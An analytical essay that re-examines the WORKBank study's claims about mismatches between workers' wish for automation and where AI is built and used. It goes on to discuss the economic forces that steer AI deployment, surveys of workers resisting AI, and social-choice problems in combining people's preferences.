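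The fifth column shows that workers' desire for automation and experts' ratings of AI capability are only weakly related. Workers want 55.8% of the tasks automated and experts think AI can do 74.8%, so if the two scores were unrelated, 55.8% × 74.8% = 41.7% of tasks would be in the Green Light zone. The actual share is only slightly higher, and the correlation between the scores is 0.17.

Some of that weakness is due to noisy ratings. By the earlier estimate, real differences between tasks make up only about 30% of the variance in WORKBank's desire scores. They make up perhaps 70% of the variance in the average of two experts' ratings. Correcting for the noise in both would raise the correlation to about 0.37. This is a rough upper estimate, but it suggests that workers' wishes and AI's abilities are more closely related than the published correlation indicates. They would still often differ,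 partly because the tasks exposed to AI tend to be ones that workers like, as Ranjit and colleagues found.

### Forty-one per cent compared with what?

For the start-up comparison, Shao and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to identify 1,723 companies that work on AI among the 5,156 that Y Combinator listed in April 2025, and to match them to WORKBank's tasks. Of these matches, 41.0% fell in the Red Light and Low Priority zones, where desire for automation is low. They call this one of their "critical mismatches", and Stanford HAI publicised it as significant.

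But 44.2% of WORKBank's tasks are in those two zones. If start-ups had picked their tasks by lottery, about 44% of the matches would have landed there, so 41.0% is slightly *less* than chance would produce. The number of matches per unwanted task, divided by the number per wanted task, is

(41.0 / 44.2) ÷ (59.0 / 55.8) = 0.88

which means that unwanted tasks drew about 12% fewer matches each. Even that difference may be accidental, since Shao and colleagues themselves report no significant difference between the zones in the average number of companies per task. Their own test therefore contradicts the idea that start-ups are drawn to work people want to keep.

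The baseline depends on the cutoff for "wanted". Workers rated 46.1% of tasks above 3, so a cutoff just above 3 would make 53.9% of tasks unwanted, and start-ups would seem to be avoiding them quite strongly. The zones use a lower cutoff, which isn't given in the study's text, but counting tasks that average exactly 3 as wanted would explain the gap between 53.9% and 44.2%. About 80 of the 844 tasks would have to average exactly 3, which is plausible when so few people rated each one. Because the 41.0% figure uses the zones, it should be compared with 44.2%.

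Descriptions of what the 41.0% counts also differ. Shao and colleagues call it a share of matches in one place and a share of companies in another, while Stanford HAI calls it a share of tasks. These would be different numbers, because a company can match several tasks in different zones. The calculation above assumes it is a share of matches, the description used in the study's main list of findings and on the project's website.

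Shao and colleagues also make a milder complaint that holds up better, which is that investment doesn't skew towards the tasks workers want. An even spread is enough to support this complaint if you think investment should favour those tasks. The data are also consistent with a moderate skew. If only 30% of the variance in desire scores is real, nearly a third of tasks are probably in the wrong group, which makes the wanted and unwanted tasks look more alike than they are. The observed 12% shortfall would then correspond to a true shortfall of about 30%, though there may be no true shortfall, since the observed difference isn't statistically significant.

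Counting tasks is an imperfect baseline for investment because it gives a geographer's task the same weight as a bookkeeper's, although there are far more bookkeepers to sell to. Weighting each task by the number of people who do it, or by their total pay, would show whether start-ups neglect unusually large groups of willing customers.

### What a language model counts as a match

Shao and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to judge, from a short description of each company, whether the people who do a task were "a primary or explicitly intended user group" for its product. The answer shows who the product is for, but not whether it automates the task. A company that sells page-layout software to editors would match tasks that editors don't want automated, even if they love the software. Shao and colleagues told the model to answer "no" when in doubt, but they don't describe checking its answers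 against human judgement.

Their comparison with research papers shows how such a test can go wrong. They searched for papers on language models that mentioned agents or systems, found 17,064, and had the same model select the 1,222 that describe a working AI agent. They report that these papers lean towards the R&D Opportunity zone, where workers want automation that AI can't yet provide. But 1,169 of the papers, or 96%, matched the same task, in which computer research scientists apply "theoretical expertise and innovation to create or apply new technology", and 91% matched programmers' task of repairing or extending existing programs.

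Almost any paper about a new AI system matches the first description, because computer research scientists invent such systems. The match doesn't show whose work the system would take over. The apparent lean towards wanted but difficult tasks may therefore depend largely on which zone a few computing tasks fall in. Researchers could test this by dropping those tasks to see whether the result holds, and by having people check a few hundred matches by hand.

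Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JobBench*, repeated both comparisons with a newer language model, 3,516 papers and 2,283 AI start-ups. They looked only at 35 occupations whose workers are keen on automation, so their results can't show whether AI is being deployed where workers don't want it. Within this group, papers and start-ups both focused more on occupations in which AI agents scored worse on JobBench's tests, with correlations of −0.15 and −0.34. With only 35 occupations, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the start-up result is barely significant and the result for papers isn't. If the start-up pattern is real, it is good news for workers, because companies would be trying to automate work that workers want automated and AI still does badly.

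Developers also steer AI through the tests they try to improve on. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) links the questions in OLMES, a standard set of tests for language models, to 24 broad work activities and to WORKBank's ratings. It reports that 6% of the tests' weight falls on activities where workers welcome both automation and help from AI, while 27–29% falls on activities where they want little or no AI involvement. If the activities were spread evenly over the four possible combinations of wishes, each combination would get 25%, so 27–29% would be ordinary and 6% would be surprisingly low. Most of the questions concern finding and processing information, which is easier to test than coordinating a team.

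### The ten keenest occupations

The third comparison uses Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations with the highest average desire for automation accounted for 1.26% of use. Shao and colleagues conclude that demand for AI in these jobs doesn't yet show up in usage data.

The figure means that the ten occupations whose workers most want automation account for slightly more Claude use than average. Anthropic's data cover all 923 occupations in O\*NET, so an even spread of use would give any ten of them 1.1%. If the data covered only the 104 occupations in WORKBank, an even spread would give ten of them 9.6%.

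The ten occupations' share of employment would be a better baseline than either of these, because occupations vary so much in size, but Shao and colleagues don't report it. If the ten account for 1% of American workers, their share of AI use is about 25% higher than their share of employment. If they account for 5%, their share of use is only a quarter of their share of employment.

The large share of chats about computing further complicates this comparison. By Yin and Ogut's figures, computer and mathematical jobs make up 3.4% of employment but about 32% of Claude chats, which leaves 68% of chats for the other 96.6% of workers. An occupation outside computing therefore typically has a share of chats only about 0.7 times its share of employment. At that ratio, the ten occupations would account for 1.26% of chats if none were in computing and together they employed about 1.8% of workers.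 Their real share of employment could easily be near that, since jobs such as tax preparer and payroll clerk, whose tasks are among those workers most want automated, employ relatively few people.

So the 1.26% can't show a mismatch until someone counts how many people work in those ten jobs, and even then the usage data would be nearly two years old.

### The map has aged

The experts' ratings describe the AI of early 2025. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly AI has been improving at this sort of work. They had 41 language models attempt about 12,000 examples of 6,648 O\*NET tasks that involve text. People with experience of the job scored the answers from 1 to 9, with 7 meaning that a manager would accept the answer without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from about 60% in the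 second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

The title refers to two ways AI might advance. In a crashing wave, AI would quickly go from failing at nearly all tasks of a certain length to succeeding at nearly all of them. In a rising tide, it would improve gradually on tasks of every length. Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide, since newer models beat older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Capability has therefore probably risen across the full range of WORKBank's tasks rather than in one group of them. They estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that pace has continued, AI now fails at these tasks 35–42% less often than when WORKBank's experts rated it.

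Progress on complete jobs has been more abrupt. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, measures the share of real freelance projects that AI agents finish to a professional standard. The best agent completed 2.5% in October 2025. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reported that the figure was still below 5% in mid-2026. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

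Steady improvement can produce a jump like this, because a project fails if any essential part fails. Suppose a project has 20 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 83% of the time finishes 0.83²⁰, or about 2.4%, of such projects. At 95.7% per step, it finishes about 41%. Real projects are more complicated, but the arithmetic shows why a judgement that AI "can't do" a long task may suddenly become outdated.

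When AI becomes able to do a task, the task moves from the R&D Opportunity zone to Green Light if workers want it automated, or from Low Priority to Red Light if they don't. Many tasks have probably moved since early 2025, though nobody seems to have re-rated the 844 tasks. If AI could do all 844 and workers' wishes stayed the same, Green Light would grow from 43.1% to 55.8% of tasks and Red Light from 31.6% to 44.2%. The tasks AI became able to do would be split almost evenly between those workers want automated and those they want to keep.

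The experts' original ratings may also have overstated what AI could do. They placed three quarters of the tasks on the high-capability side, but months later the best agent finished only one freelance project in forty. In spring 2026, Li and colleagues tested agents on duties that workers want to delegate, such as checking facts against several sources, which is part of a reporter's job. The best agent scored 45.9%. The researchers had deliberately made the tests hard by including files that contradict each other, and scores on an easier set were 26 to 31 points higher. Some tasks in the Green Light zone may therefore have become feasible only recently, which would make it unfair to fault start-ups for not automating them in 2025.

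### A better test

A sound test would compare tasks that AI does equally well and measure whether people use AI more for the ones they want automated. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) makes a prediction that this test could check, arguing that exposure scores overstate likely adoption in the Red Light zone because workers who have a say in how they work will not use AI for tasks they want to keep.

Public data on desire and adoption already exist. WORKBank has desire scores by task, and Bick and colleagues have adoption rates for O\*NET's detailed activities. O\*NET links the tasks to the activities. For example, the task "Compile financial data to prepare quarterly budget reports" belongs to the activity "Prepare financial documents, reports, or budgets". For capability, researchers could use the success rates that Mertens and colleagues measured, which also follow O\*NET's tasks and are newer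 than the experts' ratings.

This **invented** example shows why capability has to be part of the test. It covers 80 tasks, and the percentages are average adoption rates.

| Invented data | Wanted tasks | Unwanted tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the task well | 40% (30 tasks) | 34% (10 tasks) | 6 points |
| AI does the task badly | 14% (10 tasks) | 8% (30 tasks) | 6 points |
| All tasks | 33.5% | 14.5% | 19 points |

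The average is (30 × 40 + 10 × 14) / 40 = 33.5% for all wanted tasks and (10 × 34 + 30 × 8) / 40 = 14.5% for all unwanted tasks. This 19-point gap in the bottom row overstates how closely AI use follows workers' wishes, because AI is good at most of the wanted tasks and bad at most of the unwanted ones. Among tasks AI does equally well, the gap is only 6 points, so the other 13 points come from capability. Desire and capability are less closely related in WORKBank than in this example, so the correction there would probably be smaller.

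With real data, researchers could keep the full scales instead of splitting them in two and fit the equation

adoption rate = a + b × desire + c × capability

in which *b* is how many points adoption rises for each extra point of desire when capability stays the same. A *b* near zero would mean that AI use takes no account of what workers want, and a negative *b* would mean that it concentrates on work they would rather keep.

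With so few ratings per task, the test could reliably detect only a fairly large gap in adoption between wanted and unwanted tasks. Suppose WORKBank's tasks correspond to 400 of O\*NET's activities, half of them wanted, and measured adoption rates have a standard deviation of 18 points. The measured gap would then have a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Misclassified tasks would shrink any true gap to a little over a third of its size, so the true gap would have to be about 14 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the test detected no gap, a smaller one could still exist.

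A positive result would also not show whether people use AI for a task because they wanted it automated, or want it automated because they have used AI for it. WORKBank's ratings were collected before the adoption survey began in August 2025, which makes the second explanation less likely, but many WORKBank participants already used AI. Comparing desire for automation in early 2025 with the *change* in adoption across the survey's four waves would provide stronger evidence.

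No published study appears to have joined these two datasets. The closest evidence is about individuals. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* found that people who had already used AI for a task had 42% higher odds of preferring a more automated arrangement for it, after adjusting for trust in AI and other factors. But this could be true even if AI companies ignored what workers want, because the keenest people in any job are likely to be the first to try a new tool.

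### Wanted but little used

The published figures don't show that AI is going mainly to tasks people want to keep. They fit better with start-ups paying little attention to workers' wishes, or following them slightly, but are too noisy to show which. The Claude figure adds little without employment data, and the research-paper figure mostly reflects what the papers are about.

Record-keeping may be a better example of a mismatch between what workers want automated and where AI is used. Eight of the twenty tasks that workers in Shao and colleagues' survey most wanted automated involve keeping records, files or logs. They include emergency dispatchers' files on staff call-outs (4.67), support technicians' records of computer problems (4.50) and petroleum engineers' records of drilling (4.33). Yet maintaining records had the lowest adoption rate of the ten tasks in Epoch AI's July survey, at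 25%. Bick and colleagues also found that people generally use AI less for clerical work than exposure scores predict, and that nobody in their sample used it to record service or repair work.

These examples come from the extremes of separate surveys, so they justify running the full test but can't replace it. Workers may also overlook AI already built into their record-keeping software. The obstacle may not be a shortage of AI, since ordinary software could automate many of these records if employers bought it and connected it to their other systems.

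Cases where AI does work that people want to keep are harder to find. Database administrators rated having AI write database descriptions at only 1.67, while people who design computer systems are among the heaviest users of AI, with an adoption rate of 60%. But only a handful of administrators rated that task, and the adoption rate includes any amount of help from AI.

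## What decides where AI is built and used

If start-ups pay little attention to which tasks workers want automated, other factors must decide where AI is built and used. The main ones are how easily developers can train AI to do a task, who pays for it, how much freedom workers have to use it, and what AI companies are trying to build. Each factor brings the use of AI closer to what people want in some kinds of work and further from it in others.

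### Work that a computer can check

AI companies now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. This method suits programming, because a computer can run the code and check whether it works, but not psychotherapy, because therapists disagree about what counts as a good result.

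*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash to estimate how well each of 17,951 O\*NET tasks suits this kind of training. Tasks that need a human body, 44% of the total, scored 0. The model rated the rest on eight qualities, such as whether software can check the result and whether developers can cheaply simulate the workplace. On a scale from 0 to 100, data entry keyers scored highest at 76, payroll clerks scored 75 and tax preparers 71, while dishwashers and housekeeping cleaners scored 0. Two other language models ranked the occupations almost identically, but all three may share the same mistakes, and only AI's later progress can show whether the scores predict anything.

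In office work, this influence mostly directs AI towards tasks people want automated. Payroll clerks and tax preparers gave some of the highest scores in WORKBank for wanting automation, and Friis and Riley found that the public objects far less to automating file clerks than therapists. Housework is an exception, because people want a robot to scrub the bathroom floor but training in software does little to provide one. Insurance is also an exception. Claims clerks score 70 on the index, yet only 5% of Americans told Pew they would let AI decide claims without human review.

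Developers' tests favour the same kinds of work as their training. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched 43 sets of tests for AI agents to O\*NET and found that most of the examples involve computing, which by their count employs 7.6% of American workers. Software could in principle handle 88% of the work in management and 70% in law, but these fields account for only 1.4% and 0.3% of the examples. Wang and colleagues blame "methodological convenience", meaning that developers favour work that is easy to describe and check. They point out that an AI that programs well can build tools for other fields, so the neglect may be less serious than the counts suggest.

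Where results are hard to check, developers can record people at work and train AI on the recordings. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite a report that Meta captures its employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screenshots for this purpose. Although Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) object in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that few employees would willingly train an AI system designed to replace them, an employer that can record its staff doesn't need them to be willing.

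### Who pays, and for what

Most firms buy AI to save money, and labour is the largest cost at almost every company. Brynjolfsson (2022) adds in *The Turing Trap* that managers often find it easier to cut costs than to win new customers. They can also test a replacement quickly by comparing the cost of one task before and after. With a tool that lets staff do something new, managers may have to reorganise the whole business before they know whether it pays.

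The people who buy AI often don't do the work it automates or receive the results. When a health insurer buys software to process claims, its clerks have to use it and patients are affected by the decisions, but their wishes influence the purchase only if ignoring them costs the insurer money. The results aren't always bad, since a clerk may be glad to lose the paperwork.

The incentive works more clearly against workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, perhaps because they have a strong union or rare knowledge. An employer that automates such a job can keep this extra pay, which economists call a rent, even if the machine is no more productive than the worker. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024) estimates that automation in the United States targeted high-rent tasks between 1980 and 2016, and that the resulting inefficiency cancelled 60–90% of the productivity gains from automation.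 The estimate depends on a model of the whole economy and covers a period before chatbots, so it may not hold for AI. If the pattern does hold, firms have the most reason to automate the jobs that workers would least want to lose.

Firms also save money by not checking AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies a risky group of tasks that are cheap to automate but whose results are too expensive to verify. Pew's respondents often wanted a human to do the final review, even for booking appointments. Each review reduces the savings from automation, so firms have a reason to do fewer reviews than their customers would like.

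Some firms adopt AI before it saves them anything. Acemoglu told MIT Sloan that much of the excessive automation is herd behaviour. He said other companies accept poor results now because they hope to gather data and be ahead of their rivals in ten years.

### Why clerks wait and executives don't

Clerical workers use AI much less than exposure scores predict, while people who control their own work often use it more. The table shows some of the largest gaps that Bick and colleagues found.

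| Occupation | Predicted to use AI | Use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Data entry keyers | 56% | 27% |
| Insurance claims clerks | 61% | 34% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |

Bick and colleagues suggest that clerks face compliance rules and limits on using confidential data, and may lack technical skills or gain little from working faster. A chief executive, by contrast, can try a chatbot without asking anyone. These explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't measure rules, skills or autonomy, so it can't show how much each one matters.

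The survey offers better evidence that people learn from using AI for one task and then extend it to others. Bick and colleagues estimate that a worker who uses AI for half of her other tasks is about 27 percentage points more likely to use it for a given task than a worker who uses it for none. People who are enthusiastic about AI would show the same pattern even if they learned nothing from one task to the next. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each worker's use of AI on her other tasks from how often other people use AI for those tasks. If they are right, a clerk whose employer bars AI from customers' files may never get the first experience that would lead her to use it for other tasks.

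These restrictions keep AI away from some workers who would welcome it. Data entry keyers rank first among jobs that AI could learn, and record-keeping is among the work people most want automated, yet only about a quarter of data entry keyers use AI. But patients may welcome the same restrictions on the medical secretaries who handle their files. Autonomous workers such as executives can choose for themselves whether to use AI, so a high adoption rate among them is better evidence of what they want than the same rate would be among clerks.

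### What AI companies are trying to build

The goal set in OpenAI's charter is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition covers work that people want to keep as well as work they want to give up. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also cite a report that OpenAI expects the entire economy "to become a Reinforcement Learning Machine", with AI systems training on recordings of professionals' daily work.

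The company also wants to automate its own research. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Faster research helps an AI company build better models, so the company benefits even if no customer asks for an automated researcher. It is unclear whether the public wants one. Curing diseases was the most popular hope in Anthropic's Public Record, and AI that can do research might help with that. But only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed.

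Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that the pursuit of AGI has become an ideology that draws money and talent towards replacing people. Brynjolfsson offers a simpler explanation for why researchers want to copy human abilities. A professor choosing a project for a graduate student knows that a task people already do is possible and useful, which may not be true of a task nobody has done.

### How a profitable choice can do harm

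Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *The Wrong Kind of AI?*, worry about "so-so" automation, which is just good enough for firms to adopt but hardly more productive than the workers it replaces. Very productive automation also displaces workers, but it makes goods cheaper and people richer, which creates demand for other work. So-so automation brings little of this benefit. Bloomberg's *How ‘Meh’ AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025) gives self-checkout tills and automated phone menus as examples.

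Suppose a broadband company answers 100,000 support calls a year. The ten people who answer them cost $600,000 in total, or $6 a call. An AI phone agent would cost $5 a call. The agent takes four minutes longer to solve a typical problem, which costs the caller $1 if an hour of their time is worth $15. All ten workers find new jobs, but the new jobs pay $4,000 a year less, and each worker would give up another $1,000 for work they liked as much as their old job. The second column of figures shows what happens if the agent costs only $3 a call.

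| Yearly gain or loss | AI at $5 a call | AI at $3 a call |
|---|---|---|
| Company | +$100,000 | +$300,000 |
| Callers | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Workers | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Total | −$50,000 | +$150,000 |

At $5 a call, the company makes $100,000 by imposing losses of $150,000 on callers and workers. At $3, they lose just as much, but the company gains enough to compensate them and still come out ahead. The company would buy the agent in both cases, and nothing obliges it to compensate them.

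Acemoglu and Restrepo list several reasons why firms might choose too much automation. Many governments tax wages more heavily than machines. Employment may benefit society in ways that employers ignore, such as by making people happier and better citizens. Researchers tend to follow whichever approach is already ahead, even if another would have been more productive. In 2019 Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledged that they had no definitive evidence that AI was developing in the wrong direction, only reasons to doubt that the market would correct it.

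Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) model part of this argument mathematically in *Steering Technological Progress*. They show that firms give too little weight to the meaning, satisfaction and companionship people get from their jobs, because wages don't fully reflect these things. When workers have bargaining power, firms in the model also choose technology that makes workers easier to replace, even if it is less efficient. A planner who cared enough about workers would choose technology that keeps them more efficient and harder to replace, and would also consider what they get from their jobs besides pay.

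Brynjolfsson thinks the largest loss may be the technology firms never build because they are busy building machines that imitate people. He imagines that the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, including herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick. They would have had plenty of leisure but nothing like modern living standards or medicine, because most of the value created since has come from new goods and services. In his "Turing trap", machines have replaced people so thoroughly that workers no longer have the bargaining power to demand a share of the proceeds.

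### The case for leaving it to the market

In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, Gans replies that anyone who wants to steer AI must first identify what the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution. He also doubts that anyone can predict which technologies will help workers. Acemoglu and colleagues count only technology that creates new tasks as unambiguously good for workers, partly because tools that spread a skill can lower the pay of those who already have it. Gans points out that teaching everyone to read also lowered the pay of people who already could, yet nobody calls universal education bad for workers. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) similarly argues that millions of business decisions shape technology's effects on jobs in ways no policy plan can control.

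Those decisions do respond to people's preferences. Workers who dislike a change can ask for higher pay or leave, and customers can pay extra for a human. Suppose the broadband company has 50,000 customers and makes $200 a year from each. If 1% of them leave because they hate the phone agent, it loses $100,000, which cancels all its savings from paying $5 a call instead of $6. The company would then have good reason to bring back its staff, even if no one had run a survey.

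Automation can also help people who aren't surveyed. If the agent costs $3 a call and competition forces the company to pass on the whole saving, each customer's bill falls by $6 a year, while the longer calls cost the average customer $2. Customers polled about phone agents would report the irritation but probably not the lower bill. Other workers may gain too. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue in *The Turing Transformation* that AI built to automate one task often makes people better at other tasks. Korinek and Stiglitz say navigation software helps workers because it lets people who don't know the streets work as drivers, though a taxi driver who spent years memorising those streets might call it automation.

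The model by Korinek and Stiglitz partly supports this reply. In its simplest version, with competitive firms and no unpriced effects, the unregulated market is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could become better off without someone else becoming worse off. A Pareto efficient outcome can still leave a few people with nearly everything. Markets also give more weight to the wishes of people with more money.

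Who is right therefore depends largely on how easily people can go elsewhere. Customers can compare tax preparers every spring, so a preparer who ignores their wishes will probably lose business. Broadband customers in the middle of a contract and patients whose employer chose the insurer have less influence. Workers' influence depends on whether another employer would pay as much for the same skills. Gans is right to ask for evidence of a specific failure, and health insurance looks like a promising place to find one.

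Even where the market fails, steering AI may not be the best remedy. Korinek and Stiglitz's 2026 version of *Steering Technological Progress* finds that steering brings larger benefits when social safety nets are less efficient. As technology reduces the value of labour, those benefits grow and then shrink, until it makes more sense to redistribute income than to protect the remaining jobs.

### Sabotage, real and alleged

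Workers who can't easily leave may resist in other ways. In April 2026 the software company Writer, which sells AI agents to businesses, published a survey it had run with the research firm Workplace Intelligence. Angelo (2026), in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*, reported that 29% of the 1,200 employees surveyed in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe were "actively trying to sabotage" their company's adoption of AI. Among Generation Z, the youngest workers, the figure was 44%.

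The survey defined sabotage broadly. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* says it included opting out of AI training, ignoring company guidelines on AI and refusing to use the tools. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also lists putting company information into unapproved public AI tools, tampering with performance reviews and deliberately doing poor work to make AI look bad. Someone who pastes a contract into an unapproved chatbot is breaking a rule, but may well want more AI than the employer allows.

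An earlier Writer survey gives a better idea of how common deliberate resistance is. Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI* reports that 31% of staff met a similarly broad definition of sabotage, but only about one in ten had deliberately lowered the quality of their work, tampered with performance metrics or refused to use AI at all. Fear is also a less common motive than Angelo's headline suggests. In the 2026 survey, 30% of those who admitted to sabotage said their main reason was fear of losing their job to AI, or about 9% of all employees surveyed.

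Writer sells AI agents to executives, so it has an interest in how they see the problem. Its press release led with the finding that 60% of companies plan to lay off employees who won't adopt AI, which doesn't show how many have done so. Writer says its respondents were people using AI at work, so the survey probably missed many people who avoid it altogether.

Software Finder, a website that helps companies choose software, surveyed 1,005 employed Americans in June 2026. Half said they were actively resisting new AI tools, which could mean anything from complaining about them to refusing to use them. Fear of becoming replaceable was cited by 45% as a reason for holding back. Only 16% believed their company was adopting AI for its business value rather than because of hype or competitive pressure, which fits Acemoglu's remark about herd behaviour. In addition, 13% admitted they had pretended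 to use an AI tool while doing the task by hand, so an employer that tracks log-ins could count them as satisfied users.

Resisters earned about 20% less than people who embraced AI ($65,645 against $81,526). Lichtenberg suggests that this is because managers and other well-paid people are more likely to adopt AI, not because using it raises pay. He also proposes that falling wages could explain the backlash, citing a study by the investment firm Apollo. The study found that after 2023, real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less in the occupations most exposed to AI than in others, with no significant effect on employment. But Apollo measured exposure with Claude usage data, and Yin and Ogut found that estimates of AI's effect on employment can change direction depending on which usage data researchers choose. Neither Apollo's study nor the figures from the two surveys show that workers resisted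 because of their pay.

Workers may also resist AI that doesn't take away work they want to keep. Acemoglu and colleagues note that workers may resist even tools designed to make their skills more valuable, if they first have to learn something new and change how they work. An employer can find out whether this is why staff are resisting a tool by giving them paid time to learn it and then letting them choose whether to use it.

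## Combining many people's preferences into one ranking

An employer who wants to follow people's wishes about AI has to combine them somehow, because people disagree. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) distinguishes the format for collecting preferences, such as ratings, rankings or points, from the rule that combines them. Changing either one can change which task comes first, even if nobody changes their mind.

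### One panel, three winners

Suppose a hospital can afford one AI project and asks nine people about three tasks: writing medical notes, giving therapy and checking invoices. Four are staff who do this work, three are patients and two are other taxpayers. They rate each task on WORKBank's scale, from 1 (don't want AI to do it at all) to 5 (want AI to do it entirely). For simplicity, everyone in a group gives the same ratings.

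| Group | Notes | Therapy | Invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (4) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Patients (3) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Taxpayers (2) | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The staff would happily give up writing notes but think therapy needs a person. The patients have waited months for a therapist. The taxpayers want fewer billing mistakes and dislike the idea of microphones at the bedside.

The hospital could choose the task with the highest mean rating or the one that the most people approve of by rating it 4 or 5. It could also use a Borda count, in which each person gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last.

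| Rule | Notes | Therapy | Invoices | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.11 | Invoices |
| Approvals | 4 | 5 | 2 | Therapy |
| Borda points | 11 | 8 | 8 | Notes |

Therapy is the only task with majority approval, but it has the lowest mean rating because the staff strongly dislike it, and an approval count doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Invoices have the highest mean although only two people rate them above 3. Notes win the Borda count because they are the staff's first choice and the patients' second.

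The hospital could instead have the panel vote on each pair of tasks. Notes beat invoices by 7 to 2, invoices beat therapy by 6 to 3, and therapy beats notes by 5 to 4. Whichever task the hospital picks, most of the panel would prefer another. If the panel votes on one pair first and then between the winner and the remaining task, whoever picks the first pair can choose the result.

Researchers use different rules to combine preferences, sometimes within one study. Shao and colleagues averaged workers' ratings of automation desire but used a majority vote to assign each task a level on the Human Agency Scale. Researchers could easily test how much such choices matter. For *VoteLab* (2023), 120 people answered the same questions about COVID-19 in four voting formats, and a survey about AI could use the same design for questions about tasks.

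### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings has some fault of this kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, when there are three or more options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people submit.
- It always produces an order, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
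- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective order does too.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.
- The order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that choosing only a winner instead of a full ranking doesn't help, because a similar theorem applies.

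In the hospital example, voting on pairs breaks the second condition and the Borda count breaks the fifth. Breaking the fifth matters more here than in an election, because researchers decide how finely to divide the work. Suppose the list splits therapy into therapy by text and therapy by voice, and everyone slightly prefers text. With four options, a first choice earns three points. Therapy by text now wins with 17 points, ahead of notes with 15, although nobody has changed their mind about AI therapy. O\*NET lists many similar record-keeping tasks, so a Borda count over its tasks could easily go wrong in the same way.

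A survey that asks people which of two tasks they would rather hand over can have the same problem. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) studies the standard method for turning such comparisons into scores, which developers use to train chatbots on human feedback. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the method ranks options exactly as a Borda count would. It favours compromises over options that divide people, and adding near-copies of an option can change the ranking.

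The first condition may be stricter than the hospital needs. If everyone judged the tasks by how personal they are, with invoices at one end, therapy at the other and notes in between, nobody would rank notes last. The taxpayers rank notes last because of the microphones. If they ranked notes second, notes would beat both other tasks and the circle would disappear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to such a pattern, which is a reason to hold the discussion before the vote.

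### What ratings add, and how they mislead

Ratings contain more information than rankings, and some rules that use them meet all of Arrow's conditions, reworded for ratings. One such rule compares each task's median, the middle of its nine ratings when sorted. On the hospital's panel, therapy wins with a median of 4, while the other two tasks each have a median of 3. But this works only if people mean roughly the same thing by a 4. If their standards can differ freely, ratings provide no more usable information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

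A mean requires an even stronger assumption, that a patient's step from 1 to 2 equals a nurse's step from 4 to 5. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that Arrow's theorem still holds when we measure how strongly each person feels, unless those strengths can be compared between people. In WORKBank, workers who earned over $529,000 gave ratings about 0.7 points higher than those who earned under $30,000, after adjusting for other traits. They may want automation more or just score more generously.

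Means are also easy to manipulate. Suppose one of the four staff is an accounts clerk who fears for her job and lowers her rating for invoices from 3 to 1. The mean for invoices falls to 2.89, which puts notes first, but the median stays at 3. People can manipulate a Borda count by ranking a strong rival to their favorite last, and Borda reportedly answered this objection by saying that he intended his method for honest people.

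The clerk's answer is truthful in a sense, since she doesn't want AI to check invoices if that means losing her job. But the hospital may conclude that she likes checking invoices, when a promise to keep her on would change her answer. WORKBank's separate questions about enjoyment and fear of job loss help avoid this mistake, but they don't show how much automation a worker would want if her job were secure. A better survey would ask people to rate their desire for automation a second time, assuming their job and pay are safe.

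Workers may also hide that they want AI. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American remote workers to sort images with AI recommendations. An evaluator's feedback would influence whether they got more work. Workers followed the AI less and performed worse when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it. The experiment measured behaviour rather than survey answers, but it suggests that an employer should let someone else run the survey and should not see respondents' names.

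### Whose answer counts

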